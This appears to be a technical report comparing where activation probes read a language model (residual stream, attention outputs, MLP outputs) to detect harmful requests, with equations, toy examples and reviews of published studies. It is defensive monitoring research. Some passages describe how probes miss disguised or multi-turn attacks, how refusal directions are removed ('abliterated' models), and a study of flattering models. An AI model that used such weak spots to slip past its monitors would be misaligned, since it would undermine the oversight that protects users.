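# Where to probe a language model for harmful content: residual stream, attention outputs or MLP outputs

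## The three places a probe can read in a transformer block

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way from a prompt to its next word. Developers train probes to flag harmful requests and answers, such as a request for help making a chemical weapon. A probe needs almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or a piece of one) for a simple probe that reads 46 layers at once. Running a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, takes about 8 billion. Google already uses probes in its Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues,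 2026).

Most published probes read the residual stream, the running sum that passes through the whole network. A probe can instead read the vector that the attention module or the MLP module adds to this sum. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that where a probe reads changes how well it detects harm.

### From a prompt to the next token

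Nearly all current chat models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. Each vector has $d$ numbers, from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. A series of blocks then updates the vectors. Each block contains an attention module followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

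Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a probe can score an answer while the model is still writing it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the transformer's residual stream and described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each module takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later module cancels it.

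### One block as two additions

Let $x$ be the vector that enters a block at some token position. The attention module computes a vector $a$, and the block adds it:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + a$$

The MLP takes this new state as its input, computes a vector $m$, and the block adds that too:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + a + m, \qquad m = \mathrm{MLP}(x + a)$$

These two lines define every site in this report. The *residual stream* is the accumulated vector, which is $x$ on entry, $x + a$ after attention and $x + a + m$ on exit. The *attention output* is $a$, and the *MLP output* is $m$. All of these vectors have length $d$, so the same type of classifier fits any of them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, call $a$ and $m$ module updates, as opposed to residual states. The distinction is useful because a probe on an update tests what one module has just produced, while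 a probe on a state tests everything accumulated so far.

How much has piled up is easy to count. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the two additions over the first $\ell$ blocks:

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, $x_0$. After 20 blocks it is the sum of 41 vectors: the embedding, 20 attention outputs and 20 MLP outputs.

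Of the two modules, only attention brings in information from other tokens. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head turns the state at every position into a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. An output projection then maps the results of all heads back to $d$ numbers. An MLP takes its input from one position only, though that input can include information that attention has already moved there. In the classic design it computes $m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x_{\text{mid}} + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately.

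Specifying where a probe reads also requires naming the layer. A model with 32 blocks has 32 attention outputs, 32 MLP outputs and 65 residual states, counting the embedding and the state halfway through each block. A probe can read just one of these, or it can read several layers concatenated into one vector, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do.

### Variants that go by the same names

Papers often refer to "attention activations" or "MLP activations" without specifying which tensor, and this causes problems in at least three places.

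One is inside the attention module. Before the output projection $W_O$, each head has a short result vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. Elhage and colleagues show that stacking these results and multiplying by $W_O$ is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products:

$$a = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

A researcher can probe a single $r^h$, the whole stack $r$, or $a$, which sums the contributions of all heads. Probing a single head instead of $a$ is a real change of site. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, scores every head in every layer separately and finds the signal in a small number of heads in the middle layers. Probing the stack instead of $a$ is mostly a change of coordinates. Since $w^\top a = (W_O^\top w)^\top r$, a weighted sum over the stack can reproduce any weighted sum over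 $a$, and the reverse also holds where $W_O$ is square and invertible.

The MLP has a similar split, with a bigger consequence. Its hidden layer is much wider than the residual stream, typically by a factor of four, and the down-projection squeezes it back to $d$ numbers. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) studies the hidden neurons themselves, in models that use the gated form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}^\top\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

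where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The neurons are the contents of the large bracket, and $m$ is what comes out after $W_{\text{down}}$. A linear probe on the neurons can imitate any linear probe on $m$. The reverse fails, because a map from $4d$ numbers to $d$ has to throw some patterns away. Individual neurons also mean more than individual entries of $m$. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles those axes out, whereas Barez and colleagues point out that nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it, and get the same model.

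Most current models normalise the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before a module takes it in, and leave the running sum itself unscaled. The equations above omit this step, as most papers do. The usual justification is that, for a fixed input, normalisation is equivalent to a linear map and a rescaling by a single number. But that number changes from token to token, which affects a probe's scores. For example, a probe that adds up the two entries of a state gives (1, 2) and (10, 20) scores of 3 and 30 before normalisation, and the same score afterwards. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, state that they read the residual stream before the norm. Readers need this detail, and it is often hard to find.

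Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) use the term "residual stream" even more loosely. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, they train separate probes on hidden states, attention activations and MLP activations, and describe all three as activations "from the residual stream". They also include the normalisation in the sum. The residual state has two versions per block, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) labels "pre" (before attention) and "mid" (between attention and MLP). A paper that reports a result for "the residual stream at layer 12" may mean either of these or the state on exit from the block.

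The names of the probes cause the most confusion. An "attention probe" is usually a classifier that learns how much weight to give each token, and an "MLP probe" is usually a classifier with a hidden layer. Neither name identifies the site being probed. Kramár et al. test both kinds, and both read the residual stream from a layer in the middle of the model. He et al. use "attention probe" for the classifier and "attention activations" for the site in the same paper. Their chemical-weapons tests run an attention probe on MLP activations, which is sensible even though it sounds contradictory.

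### The linear probe

The simplest classifier, and the one most comparisons of sites rely on, is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector $v$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w^\top v + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The score $s$ can be any number, and the second formula squeezes it into a probability $p$ that the content is harmful. Training needs examples with labels, $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for benign. It adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the binary cross-entropy small:

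$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

A score of 2 corresponds to $p = 0.88$. The loss is then 0.13 if the example is harmful and 2.13 if it is benign, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

A toy model with $d = 2$ shows how a probe's score depends on where it reads. Suppose that at one token of a harmful prompt, the vector entering the block is $x = (-3, 1)$, the attention module adds $a = (1, 2)$ and the MLP adds $m = (0.5, -1)$. A probe with weights $w = (1, 1)$ and bias $b = 0$ adds the two entries of the vector it reads.

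| What the probe reads | Vector | Score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream on entry, $x$ | (−3, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Attention output, $a$ | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| MLP output, $m$ | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Residual stream on exit, $x + a + m$ | (−1.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.7, the probe catches this prompt at the attention output and misses it at the other two sites. The score on exit is the sum of the three scores above it (−2 + 3 − 0.5 = 0.5), because the probe is linear and its constant is zero.

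The example is simplified. Real comparisons train a separate probe for each site, and a probe trained on the residual stream may not end up with the weights (1, 1). With weights (0, 1), it would ignore the first entry, give this prompt a score of 2 and flag it. So when a paper reports that one site beats another, it is comparing the best probes that training found at each site with the available data.

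### From token scores to one score

A probe gives a score at every token, but the label usually covers a whole prompt or a whole exchange (a request and the model's answer). An aggregation rule turns the token scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ into one number. The table shows the results of four common rules on two invented prompts of 1,000 tokens. The first prompt has a harmful passage in the middle, where 20 consecutive tokens score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The second is benign but contains one alarming word, which scores 9, and every other token scores −1.

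| Rule | Formula | Harmful passage | One alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_t \omega_t s_t$, with $\omega_t = e^{s_t/\tau} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$ and $\tau = 1$ | 4.35 | 8.57 |
| Sliding window | $\max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$, with $M = 16$ | 5 | −0.38 |

Averaging activations across a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this on real data in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model they tested. Reading only the last token works if its activations contain the relevant information from the rest of the prompt. To encourage this, they append a question about whether the prompt is dangerous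 and read the activations at the end of the question.

Softmax weighting detects the harmful passage, but it gives the stray word an even higher score. He and colleagues attribute false alarms on legitimate biology and chemistry to this behaviour, because a few technical terms can dominate the score. They instead average the eight highest-scoring windows, so that several stretches of text must score high. The score also depends heavily on the temperature $\tau$. At $\tau = 5$, which McKenzie and colleagues use, the harmful passage in the table would score −0.62, close to the plain mean.

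An attention probe replaces the weights $\omega_t$ with weights from a second learned vector, so that a token can count for a lot without itself looking harmful. For text that is still streaming, a moving average is handier than a window:

$$e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues train the probe with 16-token windows, then switch in use to a moving average, which needs only one stored number. During training they also compute a loss at every window and give more weight to windows with high scores. Otherwise the probe would be penalized for correctly classifying the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

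Each of these rules can be used at any site. If an experiment changes both the site and the rule, researchers cannot tell which change caused a difference in the results.

### Scoring the probe itself

At each threshold, a probe has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful examples it flags, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign examples it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for all thresholds, and the area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

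AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, but a service with millions of ordinary users cannot flag 30% of them. For most deployments, the rates that matter are below 1%, which is one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

Two hypothetical probes have ROC curves made of straight lines between (FPR, TPR) points. Probe A's curve connects (0, 0), (0.01, 0.90) and (1, 1). Probe B's connects (0, 0), (0.01, 0.30), (0.10, 0.97) and (1, 1).

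| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Log-space AUROC | 0.63 | 0.32 |

On a day with 100,000 benign exchanges and 100 harmful ones, each probe raises 1,000 false alarms at this setting. Probe A catches 90 of the harmful exchanges and probe B catches 30.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a deployed classifier similar to Probe B. It has nine billion parameters and reached an AUROC of 0.94, but caught only 30% of harmful cases at 1% false positives. The same effect appears in comparisons between probes. When He and colleagues changed the aggregation rule in their biology tests with Llama 3.1, AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives improved by 35.55%.

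The last row of the table is a compromise between the two measures. Log-space AUROC puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only the range from 0.001 to 0.1:

$$\text{log-space AUROC} = \frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \frac{\mathrm{TPR}(f)}{f}\,df$$

The factor in front makes a perfect probe score 1. Half of the result comes from false-positive rates below 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues adopted the measure because plain AUROC is unreliable at low false-positive rates and the true-positive rate at any single false-positive rate is too noisy. With 1,000 benign test examples, the ten highest-scoring ones set the 1% threshold, so a few unusual examples among them can shift it substantially.

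Weng and colleagues report ordinary AUROC, while He and colleagues mostly report a logarithmic version. Guessing scores 0.5 on the ordinary scale and about 0.02 on the logarithmic one, so a five-point gap on one scale is not equivalent to a five-point gap on the other.

The logarithmic measure also needs many benign examples. The chemistry tests by He and colleagues include 3,127, so a false-positive rate of 0.001 corresponds to about three mistakes, which is few but workable. They also report results separately for each source of benign text, and one source, a set of molecule-generation tasks called SmolInstruct, supplies only 50 examples. A single mistake there gives a false-positive rate of 2%. Nearly two thirds of the logarithmic range lies below 2%, where 50 examples can't distinguish one rate from another, so the SmolInstruct scores deserve little weight.

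## Probes on the residual stream and how well they work

### How the residual stream became the default

The main reason to probe the residual stream is that it leaves little out, since it is the running sum of all earlier updates. A researcher who doesn't know which module detects harmful requests can therefore probe the stream at a middle layer and expect to find the signal there. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers exchange information in two language models, supports this. It found that some layers store features in a few directions of the stream and later layers retrieve them from there.

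Teaching and tools helped too. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, uses the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues as one of three basic texts on how transformers are built. The open-source library TransformerLens has separate named hooks (points where a researcher can copy activations out) for the states entering and leaving each block, as TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* documents. But convenience can't be the whole explanation, because attention outputs and MLP outputs are just as easy to save. The notes in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* list them beside the residual states under the heading "Residual stream vectors".

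The biggest push came in 2024, from work on why chat models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the residual-stream activations of each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for harmful instructions, $\nu$ is the average for harmless ones, $\ell$ is the layer and $i$ is a token position after the instruction. This gave one candidate for each combination of position and layer. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal. The model stopped refusing when they removed it from the activations and started refusing when they added it.

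The residual stream is a natural place for this experiment, since every later module takes its input from there. But the experiment chose directions by how well they controlled the model's behaviour, and a direction that steers well may not be the best one for a classifier. All the candidate directions came from the residual stream, so the experiment did not compare it with attention or MLP outputs.

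*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) nevertheless applies the same method to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It averages the residual stream over the end of the prompt in one version and over the whole reasoning trace in another.

Detectors from the same period also used the residual stream. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis*, Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas (2024) averaged each layer's activations over the prompt and trained a separate decision-tree classifier for each layer, 32 in total for Llama 2 7B. They included a model that almost never refuses, to check that the classifiers were not just detecting that the model was about to refuse. They reported high accuracy, but the models are several generations old and the results are now mostly of historical interest.

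### Scores on unfamiliar conversations

A more demanding test is whether a probe still works on text unlike its training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, conversations in which the model's output could lead to significant harm. This target is broader than misuse because it includes legitimate requests, such as a patient's question about chest pain.

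GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, and the probes were tested on six outside datasets: general chat transcripts, tool-use dialogues, two medical collections, posts about mental health and a multilingual red-teaming set. GPT-4o also labelled the test datasets, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of turning token activations into a single score: the mean, the maximum, the last token, softmax weighting, an attention probe and the highest 40-token rolling average. The attention, softmax and mean versions did best. The last-token version did poorly throughout, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on details spread across it.

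The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets. The same type of probe scored 0.913 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.887 on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result does not depend on one very large model. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse, so word statistics alone do not explain the probe's performance. But individual words still misled the probe. For example, it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency".

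McKenzie and colleagues report different scores for prompted language models in two appendices, which makes it harder to compare prompting with the probe. The prompted Llama 3.3 70B has a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in the other. For the 8B model the two figures are 0.877 and 0.916, so its probe narrowly beats the prompted model on the lower figure and loses to it on the higher one.

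At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block users on its own. McKenzie and colleagues propose using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. They also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting noticeably improved the probe.

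None of these results compare activation sites. The researchers searched over layers and found that cross-validation accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. They did not run the same search over attention outputs or MLP outputs.

### Million-token prompts and cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues worked on the harder problem of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests for help with defensive security and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming. Their probes read prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash at a single layer, halfway through the model. The standard training set has about 3,200 examples, none of them long. The test sets include attack requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories. The matching benign prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

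The table gives results for some of their classifiers. The last column is a weighted error over all nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
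| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe that averages over tokens detects harmful content reasonably well in short prompts but is useless on long ones, because a 500-token harmful request makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token average. The attention probe has a milder form of the same problem. Its weights must add up to one over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of slightly weighted tokens can outweigh a few heavily weighted ones. Taking the highest moving average finds the attack, but it gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

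The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, keeps the learned weights but applies them only within windows of ten tokens:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. Each token in the attack now shares the weight with at most nine others, however long the prompt is. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

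In Kramár and colleagues' results, one variant of the rolling probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although they write that it outperforms every language model they tested. Coming this close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost is still impressive. Sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash brought the error below that of the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

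The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfold over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

Google's use of residual stream probes in Gemini is good evidence that they are worth deploying, but it doesn't show whether they work better than probes on attention or MLP outputs, because Kramár and colleagues compared only classifier designs, training data and random seeds. With the layer and the stream held fixed, weighted error ranged from 2.38% to 38.14% across the full set of probes. Differences that large could easily hide the effect of probing a different site.

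### The direction depends on how the probe reads the stream

Experiments on small models suggest that a probe's high score is not enough to show that it has found where the model represents harm.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (April 2026), Isaac Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction.

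Each probe learned from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. For every entry of the activation vector, it took the highest value over all tokens of the prompt. The best method then searched for the direction $w$ that most reliably ranks harmful prompts above benign ones:

$$\hat U(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big(w^\top (x_i - x_j)\big)$$

The sum is over all 10,000 pairs of a harmful activation $x_i$ and a benign activation $x_j$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is a smooth substitute for AUROC.

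Averaged over the 12 models, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The plain difference of means had a similar AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. The test set has 750 benign prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on seven or eight of them, and for one model the 95% confidence interval on the detection rate runs from 45.5% to 84.0%.

All the harmful training prompts ended with a full stop and nearly all the benign ones did not, so punctuation alone would have separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped it before training. With the best method, the probe's AUROC on abliterated models was within 0.01 of its AUROC on their instruction-tuned counterparts, so the probe does not need the refusal direction. It also reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on two harmful datasets not used in training. Dedicated classifiers can still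 do better. WildGuard, a 7B model, caught 99.6% of harmful prompts in the same test set at a 1% false positive rate.

The most important finding for choosing a site is that two quite different directions can both separate harmful from benign prompts very well. On the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the highest values over the prompt and another to the last token, using the same prompts, chat format and layer. Both had average AUROCs of about 0.99, yet they were 73° apart on average. At that angle, a step of length 1 along one direction moves only 0.29 along the other. Random directions in such a space are nearly 90° apart, so the two are related, but only weakly.

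Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction $w$ from every activation and trained new probes on what remained:

$$x' = x - (x^\top w)\,w$$

The AUROC of last-token probes fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while that of probes on the highest values changed by at most 0.02. The two kinds of probe might pick up different features, such as recognition of harm and preparation to refuse, or two views of the same feature, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Either way, "the harm direction in the residual stream" is well defined only once a researcher specifies the layer, the tokens and the pooling rule.

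Researchers also disagree on which tokens to use. McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token was the worst choice, while Llorente-Saguer found that it was the best, provided that the prompt was in the model's chat format, which adds a few tokens after the user's message. With that format, the detection rate at 1% false positives averaged 90.8%, compared with 69.3% for the last token of the raw prompt.

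Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, also prefer the last token, and found that averaging over the prompt diluted the signal. They trained a small nonlinear probe on the last token at every layer of several Qwen and Llama models. In Qwen3 4B, detection was minimal at the embedding and jumped after the first block. This is expected because the last token's embedding contains nothing about the rest of the prompt until attention brings it in. Scores were high from the first block onward and mostly kept improving with depth.

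Those curves probably overstate how well the probe detects harmful content. The training data contrasts 1,000 sexually explicit prompts with 1,000 generated descriptions of home scenes, so the task is closer to telling two topics apart than to recognising harmful intent. On a mixed dataset drawn partly from tweets, even a detector that combined five to eight layers to catch what single layers miss had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.78. Liu and colleagues tested many layers but, like the others, only one kind of site.

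### Good scores without a rival

Even without a comparison to other sites, the case for probing the residual stream is strong. Linear or nearly linear probes work there in models from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, a couple of hundred examples can be enough to train one, and Google uses the general approach in production. Anyone who needs a working detector soon and can test only one site has good reason to start with the residual stream. The probes are weakest at low false-positive rates and on disguised attacks.

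A score at one site is only a lower bound on what probes can achieve. When a probe misses 20% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, the cause could be the training data, the layer, the pooling rule, the classifier or the site. Only an experiment that changes the site alone can isolate its effect. McKenzie, Kramár, Llorente-Saguer, Liu and their colleagues did not run one, and direct comparisons have found tasks on which residual stream probes do worse than probes at another site.

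Even if the residual stream contains all the information, it isn't necessarily the best place to probe, because a probe also has to be able to read that information. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments on Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC of linear probes fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. On the same layers, a probe that scored the angle between the activation and a learned direction, ignoring the activation's length, stayed above 0.95. The information was therefore in the stream at those layers, but the linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activation's values, read it poorly.

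Using the residual stream as the standard can also bias a comparison, because researchers have spent years tuning layers, pooling rules and training settings for it. Another site tested with those settings may look worse than it is. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar effect when comparing classifiers. On general text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear classifier, reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. That gap of 0.13 is bigger than most of the differences likely to exist between sites, so a fair comparison has to tune the probe separately for each one.

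## Direct comparisons of the three sites

He et al. trained the same type of probe on residual states, attention outputs and MLP outputs, in three models and on two subjects, biological and chemical weapons. In all six combinations of model and subject, the best probe used attention or MLP outputs. It beat the residual-stream probe by 1.5 to 3.6 points in biology, where chance could explain some of the lead, and by 6.6 to 12 points in chemistry, where chance is unlikely to explain it. They did not tune the probe separately for each site, so part of the difference may come from the training settings.

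Two smaller studies compared attention outputs with the residual stream and left out MLP outputs. One found attention outputs slightly better. In the other, probes at both sites performed so well that the results don't show which site is better.

These comparisons have not changed common practice yet. In November 2026, seven months after He and colleagues published their results, *Undercurrent*, a paper on running probes inside live models, still described the residual stream as the standard place to probe.

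### Three models and two kinds of weapon

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all in versions tuned to follow instructions. At each token $t$, the probe of He and colleagues collects the vector $\phi_t^{(\ell)}$ from the chosen site in every layer, joins these vectors end to end, and computes a single weighted sum:

$$\psi_t = [\phi_t^{(1)};\ \phi_t^{(2)};\ \dots;\ \phi_t^{(L)}], \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

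The probe reads all layers at once, so no site can score best through a lucky choice of layer. For the same reason, the experiment can't show which layer a developer should use.

To score an exchange, the probe averages $z_t$ over windows of 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and then averages the eight highest windows, which gives $z_{\text{seq}}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(z_{\text{seq}})\big) + \lambda\,(1-y)\,\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

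where BCE is the binary cross-entropy, $\lambda = 0.01$, and $\mu$ is the average of $\bar z_t$ weighted by $p_t$. The second term penalises uneven scores. It applies only to benign exchanges ($y = 0$), where a lone spike usually means that a technical word has misled the probe. A harmful exchange can contain several separate harmful passages, and extending the penalty to those exchanges lowered the score in every chemistry test. In use, the probe smooths its scores with a moving average in which each new value counts for 10%.

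The biology training data consists of attacks that hide a harmful request or disguise the answer. He and colleagues tested the probes on two datasets. One combines 7,000 harmful exchanges from earlier work at Anthropic with 11,000 harmless ones from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The other, Bio-Conv, is an in-house set of biology conversations, some of which violate policy.

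The chemistry training data is synthetic. A language model split a chemical-weapons policy into single rules and generated expert and amateur personas. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained only to be helpful then wrote one harmful and one harmless query for every combination of rule, persona and persuasion tactic. The test set contains 895 harmful exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. He and colleagues compared these with benign text from seven sources, including exam questions and everyday chemistry questions.

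The score for each subject is a plain average over test sets, two in biology and seven in chemistry, as the paper's tables show. On Llama, the biology probe scores 96.00% on the first collection and 68.29% on Bio-Conv. The first set is easy enough that no site can lead by much, so a 1.5-point lead in the average could come from a 3-point lead on Bio-Conv and none on the other set.

### How far apart the sites are

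All scores are log-space AUROC, so a probe with a 12-point lead catches an average of 12 more of every 100 harmful exchanges across the low false-positive rates that this measure covers.

The table gives each update's lead over the residual stream, in points. He et al. state some of these gaps directly, and the others follow by subtraction. For example, on Llama in biology, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points and beat MLP outputs by 3.5, so MLP outputs trail the residual stream by 2.0. Where the paper gives only an upper limit, the table gives a range.

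| Subject | Model | Attention output vs residual | MLP output vs residual | Best site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.5 | −2.0 | Attention output |
| Biology | Qwen3 8B | +3.0 | +3.6 | MLP output |
| Biology | Gemma 2 9B | +2.4 | −1.1 to +2.4 | Attention output |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | +2.2 to +12 | +12 | MLP output |
| Chemistry | Qwen3 8B | −3.2 to +6.6 | +6.6 | MLP output |
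| Chemistry | Gemma 2 9B | +1.1 to +10.9 | +10.9 | MLP output |

The chemistry gaps between sites are large in practical terms. Moving the chemistry probe from the residual stream to the MLP outputs of Qwen3 8B raised its score by 6.6 points and takes almost no extra compute. By comparison, moving the probe from Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 32B raised its score by 4.3 points, from 76.22% to 80.48%.

### Does the residual stream "consistently" underperform?

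He and colleagues write in the main text that the residual stream "consistently underperforms across domains and models", but in an appendix on chemistry alone they write that it "frequently underperforms" and often ranks last.

Their numbers support the claim that the residual stream was never the best of the three sites, but not that it was always the worst. On Llama in biology it beat MLP outputs by about 2 points, and on Qwen in chemistry the stated limits are not enough to tell whether it beat attention outputs. A developer who followed the main text and moved a biology probe on Llama from the residual stream to MLP outputs would have made the probe slightly worse.

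The residual stream never ranked first in the six tests, but this is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. If all three sites were equally good and chance decided each ranking, the residual stream would miss first place in six independent tests with probability $(2/3)^6$, or about 9%. The tests aren't really independent, since the three models share their training and test data. The size of the chemistry gaps is much better evidence than the count of wins.

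### Gaps and random seeds

A probe's score varies somewhat with the random seed used in training. He et al. report the standard deviation across runs for chemistry. If the residual stream probe's score varies as much as that of the probe they measured, and the two scores vary independently, the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times the reported one.

| Model | Spread of one probe | Implied spread of a difference | Best update's lead in chemistry | Best update's lead in biology |
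|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.56 | 3.6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 1.3 | 10.9 | 2.4 |

In chemistry the leads are at least three times the spread on every model, so random seeds almost certainly don't explain them.

He and colleagues give no spread for biology. If it is similar to the spread for chemistry, which is a guess, attention's lead on Llama is less than half a standard deviation and could easily disappear in a rerun. The same is true of the residual stream's 2-point lead over MLP outputs on Llama, so that exception contradicts the word "consistently" but doesn't show that the residual stream is better there. The lead on Gemma is borderline, and the lead on Qwen looks solid. Qwen's tiny spread is somewhat suspect, though, because for an older sliding-window probe on the same model and test sets, one table gives a spread of 0.96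 and another gives 1.96, with the same mean.

If the reported gaps are averages over several runs, the noise is smaller than this. But the spread across seeds doesn't include error from the choice of test examples. SmolInstruct has only 50 examples and makes up a seventh of the chemistry average, so a 20-point swing on it moves the average by almost 3 points.

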